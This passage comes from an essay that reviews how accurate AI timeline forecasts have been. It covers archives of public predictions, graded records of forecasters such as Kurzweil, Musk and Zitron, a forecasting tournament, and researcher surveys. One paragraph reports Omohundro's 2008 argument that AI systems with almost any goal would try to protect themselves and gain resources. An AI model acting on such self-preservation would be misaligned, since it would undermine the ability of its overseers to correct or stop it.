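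| AGI researchers whom Kruel interviewed, 2011–12 | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| Participants in an AGI conference, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Participants in a conference on AGI's impacts, 2011 | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Mostly futurists, 2007 | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Participants in a general AI conference, 2006 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Experts in several technologies, 2005 | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

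AI Impacts puts the gap at roughly a decade and calls the comparison non-rigorous. The true gap could easily be smaller. Three of the surveys fall within ranges too wide to be informative. The largest difference, 23 years, is also the least reliable, because it relies on a median of 2062 for statements by people outside AI. AI Impacts elsewhere gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101, which would put the statements 16 years later than the survey instead of earlier. The differences in the remaining three comparisons average about five years.

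The gap may also be larger than it looks, for two reasons. Kruel's interviews count both as a survey and as public statements, which makes the two sources more alike. And the date in a public statement is sometimes just the year under discussion. If someone who expects AI by 2020 says that it will exist in 2060, AI Impacts records 2060, whereas a survey would have asked them for the earlier year.

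Selection could produce such a gap because people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. Kruel's interviews allow a rough test, since he approached people himself, asked them all similar questions, and published their answers with their names. If speaking in public alone made people give early dates, his AI researchers should have given dates as early as those in the archive, but their median was 11 years later. This suggests that the gap comes more from who chooses to speak than from the effect of having an audience.

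His AGI researchers fit that explanation less well. Their median of 2031 was close to that of the public statements, and nine years earlier than the median from the 2009 AGI conference. An audience might have made them bolder. However, Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, while the conference survey asked about passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, so the two groups were forecasting different things. Measuring the effect of an audience would require asking the same people the same question both anonymously and in public.

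The framing of the question can have a much larger effect than either of these. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of at least 2056 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports a median of at least 2106 from the same survey for the automation of occupations. That 50-year difference is several times the gap between statements and surveys, so small differences in what speakers and respondents meant by human-level AI could account for the entire gap.

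The people who compile an archive can also bias it. AI Impacts (2015) cites a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The archive included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". In another case, members of a group had apparently chosen whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never, and the archive kept only the answers of 70 years. AI Impacts has tried to correct such entries.

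Selection probably explains part of the gap, but there are too few data to estimate how much. People who volunteer a prediction aren't necessarily famous. Many of the futurists on the mailing lists were unknown outside their own circle, while Shannon was famous and seldom offered dates. A proper test would compare well-known and little-known people in the same field. It would measure fame by how often newspapers had mentioned each person in the year before the prediction, so that later prizes like Simon's didn't affect the result.

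### Which dates have passed

Even if the archive had included a measure of fame, it would have been a poor test of accuracy in 2012. Human-level AI didn't exist yet, so the only predictions Armstrong and Sotala could score were those whose dates had passed, such as AI by 2010, and all of these were wrong. A prediction of AI by 2050 couldn't be proved wrong for another 38 years. If famous people gave earlier dates, they would look less accurate than others at that stage, even if their dates later turned out to be closer.

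As of December 2026, more of the predicted dates have passed. Simon's deadlines were 1967 and 1980. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 paper, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky's "generation" from 1967 has also ended by any ordinary count. In Michie's poll, the 20-year and 50-year periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so about 59% of respondents expected human-level AI too early, and the 42% who chose more than 50 years were right (the percentages are rounded). But Kurzweil's bet runs until 2029, and at least half of the dates in AI Impacts' version of the archive are still in the future, since the median is 2037.

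The accuracy of later forecasts depends on how "human-level AI" is defined. In most surveys, respondents estimated the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. AI Impacts lists the definitions these surveys used.

| Definition | Median year for a 50% chance | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test (2009) | 2040 | Yes, if holding a normal conversation is enough |
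| Roughly as good as people, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (2011–12) | 2035 | Arguably |
| Able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (2012–13, four surveys) | 2040–2050 | No, since many professions require manual skill |
| Better and cheaper than human workers at every task (2016) | 2061 | No |

Under the loosest definition, researchers were too cautious. AI systems can already hold a normal conversation, but the median respondent in 2009 gave only a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. Under the strictest definitions, the early optimists are still wrong and most later forecasters can't yet be scored. A grader who chose the definition after seeing the results could make either group look accurate.

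Even with an agreed definition, a single event will determine how accurate all these forecasts are. The median forecast was 2051 among the AI researchers in the archive and 2062 among those Kruel interviewed. The first median will be closer if AI meets the definition before mid-2056, and the second will be closer if it does so later.

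## Scorecards of well-known AI forecasters

An archive with only one or two predictions per person can't show who forecasts well, because one or two correct predictions could be luck. Several reviewers have graded many predictions by the same person. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to 100%, but much of that variation comes from which predictions they chose and how strictly they interpreted them.

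### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge five predictions by what people knew at the time. The oldest is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organizers, who included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, knew as much about computers as anyone alive. They expected ten people to make a "significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues think a careful reader in 1955 would have trusted this forecast, which turned out to be badly wrong.

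Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, partly because computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context. He was right about this, mostly for the right reasons. But he also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits, and they later beat the best human players at chess. Armstrong and colleagues admit that there were good reasons to ignore him in 1965, since most confident outsiders are wrong.

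In a 1980 paper, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in it by following written rules. This "Chinese room" argument was meant to show that a program could do the same without understanding. Searle wasn't trying to forecast anything, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the paper and counted two as correct, including one that programs built from logical rules and labeled symbols would not succeed. Another reader might have drawn different predictions and given Searle a different score.

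The researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues consider it nearly certain that such systems could behave this way, but say that predicting they would requires several extra assumptions. The fifth case, Ray Kurzweil, is the only one with enough dated predictions to calculate a percentage accuracy score.

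### Ray Kurzweil's many scores

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. Earlier that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he had counted 108 predictions in the book and considered 102 of them correct or essentially correct.

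Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them in random order and made 531 judgments, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and couldn't classify 11%. A second group of volunteers, whose results appear in Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), gave harsher ratings, but these are less reliable because the group didn't grade in random order.

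Volunteers rated 12% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 true, 12% weakly true and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Some of the worst predictions were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that people could mistake for someone in the room. The engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which a supporter had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy, and found that 7% were accurate.

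| Grader | What they graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | Statements for 2009 | 30% |
| Volunteers | Predictions for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The volunteers' percentages include "weakly true" ratings. Luu objects that a weakly true statement is false as written. By his standard, the nine volunteers' score for 2009 would be 27% and the score for 2019 would be 12%.

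Kurzweil and the nine outside volunteers who graded his predictions disagree partly about dates. He says he made predictions for decades, not single years, so he counts a technology that arrived a few years late as essentially correct. The volunteers allowed only two extra years.

Kurzweil and his critics also disagree about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and graded this as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used", but IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey projecting that such chips would reach only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

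John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, offers a good test for vague claims. A forecaster shouldn't get credit for a prediction under a reading that was already true when he made it. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be so small. If smartphones satisfy that prediction, it was already true in 2005, when BlackBerrys had been on sale for years.

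Scores also depend on how graders divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed forecast about roads received half credit. Counting dependent predictions separately can instead lower a score. If three predictions rely on a fourth that fails, one grader may count four misses and another only one.

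A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers may not know how widespread the newest technologies are, while Kurzweil may overestimate their spread. Both mistakes would widen the gap between the volunteers' grades and his own.

Even if everyone agreed on the 42%, it would be hard to say whether that is a good score. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed earlier futurists on his blog Cold Takes, says no clear numerical line separates a fine record from a bad one. There is no forecast of the same events by someone else in 1999 to compare the score with. One commenter remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would be a better benchmark than any later reader's sense of what was obvious.

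Kurzweil's grades for his own predictions differ from the grades other people gave them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his exponential trends in computing held up well but that he doesn't make good use of feedback, so they would trust his model more than his judgment.

### Luu on futurists and on a skeptic

Kurzweil was one of 11 people or groups in Luu's 2022 review. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he didn't choose them for being right or wrong. Apart from Kurzweil, only the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and Patrick Dixon (10%) had made enough precise predictions for Luu to calculate an accuracy rate. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. The predictions covered technology and society in general, so they only partly test AI forecasting.

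For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he wrote in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly waits for someone to make a rash claim and then bets against it, which is a good way to win but will never give early warning of a big change. Since Luu chose the futurists for their fame and the comparison group for its accuracy, we can't use the gap between them to measure how much fame matters.

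Luu's explanation for the gap is more useful. The futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely knew, and seldom examined their mistakes. That description closely resembles Tetlock's account of hedgehogs, although Luu wrote nearly all of his review before reading other people's evaluations of forecasting methods. The accurate people knew their own industries in detail and criticized themselves. Yegge, for example, thought readers had graded him too generously. But inside knowledge wasn't always enough. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer gave the iPhone no chance of winning a significant market share.

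Luu also looked briefly at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu reviewed predictions by Zitron, a writer who may be the most widely cited AI skeptic. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive over it. Gemini reached 750 million users. He also implied that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, would not find a buyer even at $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

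Luu disliked Zitron's work from the start, and he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions rather than sampling at random. He asked with no preference for right or wrong predictions, then read the posts and removed the predictions he considered untestable or trivially true. One that he removed was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. A Reddit user had counted this as a failed prediction of collapse, but OpenAI did raise the money, so Zitron was right.

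Leaving it out was reasonable, because almost any company that is losing money must do one or the other. Easy predictions can also hide bad ones in an average Brier score. Someone who is 99% sure of ten things and wrong about all of them scores a terrible 0.98. Adding 990 correct predictions that nobody could doubt brings the average below 0.01. But a reviewer who removes easy predictions has to decide which ones are easy, and a Zitron supporter might have removed different ones.

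### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its authors grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partial hits count as half. They never change a prediction's wording after publication, and they explain every verdict, so readers can check for generous grading.

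The authors may have forecast better than chance despite scoring 48%, because they chose unusual events, such as a particular merger collapsing within a year. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would usually be right. But the authors gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they expected to get half of these predictions right or nearly all of them.

Their accuracy also varied by topic. With half credit for partial hits, predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on products and company behavior, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The samples are small, with only four predictions each on investment and geopolitics.

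The roboticist Rodney Brooks is a longtime skeptic of claims about fast progress. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050, and promised to review them every year. Because he listed them all in advance, he could not drop the failures later. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of those reviews.

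Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, forecast exact numbers. In December 2024 she answered 11 questions about the end of 2025. Five were about scores on AI tests, and she overestimated four of those scores. The exception was the mathematics test FrontierMath, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after her forecast.

Cotra's biggest miss was her forecast of the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, measured as December's revenue times 12. She expected it to grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She suspects the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which would have given about $24 billion at the same growth rate. Because she was too optimistic about capabilities but too pessimistic about sales, calling her an optimist or a pessimist would not have helped anyone correct her forecasts.

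For the end of 2026, her median for the same revenue measure was $110 billion, with a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. She also named five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do, and was about 80% sure of each. One was writing from scratch a paper publishable in a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI systems solved several famous open problems in both fields during 2026, so that forecast has almost certainly failed, though one failure in five would be consistent with her 80% confidence.

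### Five predictions in detail

jessicata, the pen name of Jessica Taylor, graded 11 predictions about 2025 by various people. She judged one correct, one partially correct, and the other nine false, mostly false or likely false. Eight of those nine expected too much from AI. The ninth was her own forecast that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle that people find easy. She warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect fast progress, so her sample probably contains too many optimists.

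Some predictions on her list for 2026 have done better. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. He was right, or at most a few months early. But Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, will almost certainly be wrong. He said that by 2026 AI would probably do any computer-based job better, faster and more cheaply than a person.

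The following table compares two of her 11 cases with statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and with a forecast by Gary Marcus that she graded as correct.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Result at the deadline | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | True of some single tasks, false of the whole job | Hospitals still employ radiologists |
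| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false | True in some fields, false in others |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False for code in general | AI writes most code at the leading AI companies |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model some basic facts about objects | None | No deadline | False for his own example |
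| Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a list of tasks | End of 2025 | True | The related bet runs to the end of 2027 |

**Hinton on radiologists.** Hinton called his forecast "just completely obvious", which suggests a probability close to 100%. In the same talk he added that it might take ten years, though people who quote him usually leave this out. By 2021 experimental systems could match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms, but none could do everything a radiologist does. His advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad. AI Forecast Ledger cites health policy institute figures showing that the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and there was still a shortage in 2025.

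**Musk on AI smarter than any human.** Taylor called Musk's forecast "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. A system can beat every human at one kind of problem and lose to most of them at another. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". After missing one deadline, he had set another a year later and changed "probably" to "for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, AI still does many ordinary paid jobs worse than a skilled person.

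**Amodei on code.** Scoring this forecast depends on how code is measured, as well as whose code Amodei meant. Taylor refused to count lines because a short script can generate millions of useless ones. She preferred to count code that large technology companies had accepted into their products, and expected AI's share of it to be below 90% in September 2025. One reader linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic. Another thought Amodei meant economically useful code, because he had been talking about jobs, but still considered him probably wrong. So the forecast missed its deadline under every interpretation they discussed. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so Amodei looks early about his own industry, but that doesn't make him right about all code.

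**LeCun on language models.** In January 2022 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models could not become intelligent by learning from text alone. He gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, models trained on text could correctly answer a question about this example, which is enough to refute his claim that they never would.

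LeCun's example failed, but the broader claim he used it to support, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, is much harder to grade. Today's leading systems also learn from images and from practice on tasks, so their success doesn't show what text alone can do. If such a system reaches human level, LeCun and his critics could both say they were right.

**Marcus on what AI would not do.** Marcus's tasks came from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. One was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass one task, on reading comprehension, by the end of 2025. A reader thought AI could probably do the coding task too, but the total would still be well within Marcus's limit of four. Marcus deserves credit for naming a number and a date, though the prediction was fairly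 safe because it gave AI only a year. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was bolder and has held up poorly, although its title doesn't define a wall or give a date for hitting it.

### Why lists of failures give no hit rate

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is a machine-written list of 44 failed predictions by 30 people. Musk appears six times, more than anyone else. The list contains no correct predictions, so his hit rate could be zero out of six or 54 out of 60. His count partly reflects how often he speaks and how closely people watch him. Famous people will therefore dominate lists like this even if they are no less accurate than others.

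Keenable also reports that only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic. This doesn't show that optimists are less accurate, because the list includes only predictions whose deadlines have passed, and skeptics often say that something will never happen, or won't happen without a new breakthrough. LeCun's claim about the table, for example, would be hard to include because it has no date.

Short summaries can misstate a prediction. According to one of the two pessimistic entries, Brooks expected the era of deep learning to end by 2020. He actually predicted that the popular press would start running stories saying it was over, which could happen while the era was still going on.

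AI Forecast Ledger counts one of its five settled predictions as correct, but it selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than typical ones. The correct one is a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the original exchange, Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and the researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. With Yudkowsky's figure at 16%, their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but at 16% he was hardly predicting that an AI would win.

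Graders can also reach opposite verdicts by choosing different data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that large technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), another machine-assisted ledger, marks this as confirmed because Microsoft, Google and Amazon together earned more than $270 billion from cloud computing. Much of that revenue comes from ordinary storage and computing unrelated to AI. The figure also combines three companies' revenue, while a stricter grader might require one company to reach $100 billion alone.

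These ledgers are still useful for finding old predictions, but their verdicts are of little use until someone checks the original wording and decides which outcome it refers to. Two AI models check AI Forecast Ledger's verdicts, but their agreement doesn't help if a verdict is based on the wrong outcome, as the one on Hinton's forecast arguably is.

### Predictions that come true late

Many failed predictions about AI describe something that happens later. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would be an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. A social-media user on Taylor's list predicted that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%, but in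 November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

These forecasts were still wrong, and anyone who had spent money relying on their dates could have lost it. Kurzweil himself says that bad timing is the main reason inventions fail. The length of the forecast also matters when judging the error. Being a year late is a small error on a forecast for 2050, but it would be twice the length of Amodei's six-month forecast.

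A prediction that comes true late is most informative when people disagreed about whether the event would happen at all. If one person said 2025, another said never, and it happened in 2026, the first was much closer. But forecasters deserve little credit for being right about the direction if everyone expected the event eventually. Most technologies that people want do improve, so an optimist who is allowed unlimited extra time will be right about many things.

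Skeptics can use the same excuse. When Zitron's predictions fail, some of his supporters say he is "just early". A company he wrote off may still fail one day, as most companies eventually do, but that wouldn't make him right about Meta in 2024.

Deadlines also affect who looks accurate. A prediction that AI will do something within a year fails if nothing happens in time, so short deadlines favor skeptics, as the one in Marcus's prediction did. Over 20 or 30 years, the skeptic is at greater risk of being wrong. To compare people fairly, a grader would need predictions that cover similar periods, or probabilities for the same event at several dates.

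### How the forecasters differ

The scorecards can't rank these people by accuracy, because hardly any two of them predicted the same events. Like the Hamilton College study, they can't show whether fame made anyone's forecasts less accurate, because they include no matched group of less-known people.

The scorecards show large differences in how forecasters treat their own records. Kurzweil's grades for himself are about twice as high as those from outside volunteers. Yegge thought his readers were too kind, and Cotra published her worst miss with a possible excuse, then made new numerical forecasts. Unlike a reputation as a visionary, these habits let readers see how wrong a forecaster usually is, though they don't guarantee accuracy.

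Overconfidence is also easier to compare than accuracy. A few failed forecasts are weak evidence of someone's hit rate, but strong evidence of overconfidence if the person was nearly certain each time. A well-calibrated forecaster would have to make about 300 statements at 99% confidence to expect three failures. Zitron emphatically rejected Google's target for Gemini and said a forecast by OpenAI should practically be a financial crime, but both companies met their numbers. Hinton called his deadline completely obvious, and Musk said "for sure" about a deadline after missing an earlier one. Optimists and skeptics about AI can need the same correction toward 50% as Tetlock's overconfident experts.

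## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress

In surveys and tournaments, unlike the scorecards, everyone answers the same questions at about the same time, and the organizers record the answers before anyone knows the outcomes. None of the organizers measured fame, so these studies can't show whether it hurts accuracy, but they do show how well a reader would have done by trusting a group instead of famous people.

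### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of these subjects. Participants first forecast alone, then debated with people of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that superforecasters and specialists did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

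By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
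| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Forecasting 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so both groups were badly wrong, though the experts did better. On the Olympiad, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16% and Paul Christiano's 8% were also well above the superforecasters' figure. However, all four results came from the same few years of rapid progress in language models, so they weren't independent of each other.

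Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The experts' advantage on AI could disappear in the overall result because so few of the questions were about these AI results. On the Brier scale, their advantage on the four adds up to about 0.94. The superforecasters could make that up by scoring just 0.03 better on each of the other 34 questions. (The institute reports standardized scores, so this is only an illustration.)

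The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters also expected less change in AI than the experts did, which made them less accurate in that field.

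Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts lost to trend extrapolation too. The institute's result combines all subjects, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

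The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it near the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

A median forecast can be much more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it and still be badly wrong about AI, because combining forecasts removes only the errors people don't share, and the superforecasters shared an error on AI. Suppose forecasts of a test score are 20 points too low on average, and individuals also vary around that average by about 20 points. One person's expected squared error is 20² + 20² = 800. For the average of 100 people whose individual errors are independent, it is 20² + 20²/100 = 404. Adding more people cannot bring this below 400, because everyone shares the first 20-point error.

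### How the 2016 researchers' forecasts turned out

AI Impacts, which edited the archive of public predictions, has also helped to run surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which collected answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each respondent considered a few of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year of deciding to try.

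In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. When Levermore multiplied or divided all their predicted waiting times by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27. When he randomly swapped the forecasts between milestones, it worsened to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would master first.

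This is a good result, but it depends on how a few milestones were graded. Levermore thought the true number reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15. If a grader changes the verdict from "not reached" to "reached" on a milestone the researchers gave a 10% chance, the average score rises by 0.025.

Some large errors also weren't visible yet when the forecasts were scored in early 2023. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. This still looked reasonable in early 2023 because AI couldn't yet do it. AI systems have since passed that level, more than 20 years ahead of the forecast.

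The forecasts from a repeat of the survey in summer 2022 were much less accurate. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the median dates from both surveys with what had happened. The 2016 medians were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The 2022 medians were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he wrote. For eight of those nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance that AI would reach the milestone so soon.

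Some of the nine had happened before the survey. In 2019 a program beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the median respondent expected AI to play well enough to win that event in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey, which they had placed four to ten years away.

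Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty. If a fairly hard task always sounds about six years away, researchers will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI masters it in 2023, the first forecast will be off by one year and the second by five, although both came from the same reasoning. Between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift this habit alone would produce, so the good score for 2016 was probably partly luck.

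### Wording and citations

Small changes in wording can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2016, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 40. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, when a consistent answer would have been 50%.

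*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in a much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Those asked to name the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by a given year put even odds 34 years away. Combining the two sets of answers gave even odds by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 result. Yet the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues cite the wording effects and the wide disagreement as reasons to doubt the forecasts' accuracy.

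These surveys also provide the best evidence on whether eminent AI researchers forecast differently from their colleagues. In 2016, neither citations nor seniority significantly predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, but researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years and those with degrees from North America in 74. The 2023 survey again found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, while respondents who had studied in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest.

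The 2016 survey data don't rule out a moderate effect of citations on forecasts. In a regression, researchers one standard deviation higher on the (logarithmic) citation measure predicted waiting times that were about 10% shorter, with a 95% range from about 30% shorter to 17% longer. The most eminent researchers were also less likely to answer the survey. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500 for a sample of those who didn't respond.

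Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an older survey in 2012 and 2013 that polled the 100 most-cited AI researchers as a separate group. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median highly cited respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, compared with 2040 for all respondents. But the highly cited group's mean date was 2072, nine years earlier than the overall mean. Toby Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were in the top 100. That is too few to establish whether the most-cited researchers expected AI sooner or later than others, because the dates varied so widely.

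A newspaper that wants researchers' opinions on when human-level AI will arrive therefore gains little by asking only the most cited researchers. The 2016 milestones that have come due could show whether citations predict accuracy, but Levermore and Alexander scored only the group's medians, not individual respondents' forecasts.

### Metaculus on AI

Researchers rarely learn whether their survey answers were accurate, but Metaculus scores its forecasters. For each question, the site publishes a community prediction, a median weighted toward recent forecasts. It also calculates a second aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and then moves the result away from 50%. In 2023, Metaculus scored both aggregates on all its resolved AI questions.

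| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The numerical score extends the Brier score to quantities. For a forecast of the percentage AI will get on a test, it is the average of the Brier scores for the implied probabilities that the result will be at most 10%, at most 11% and so on. Lower scores are again better.

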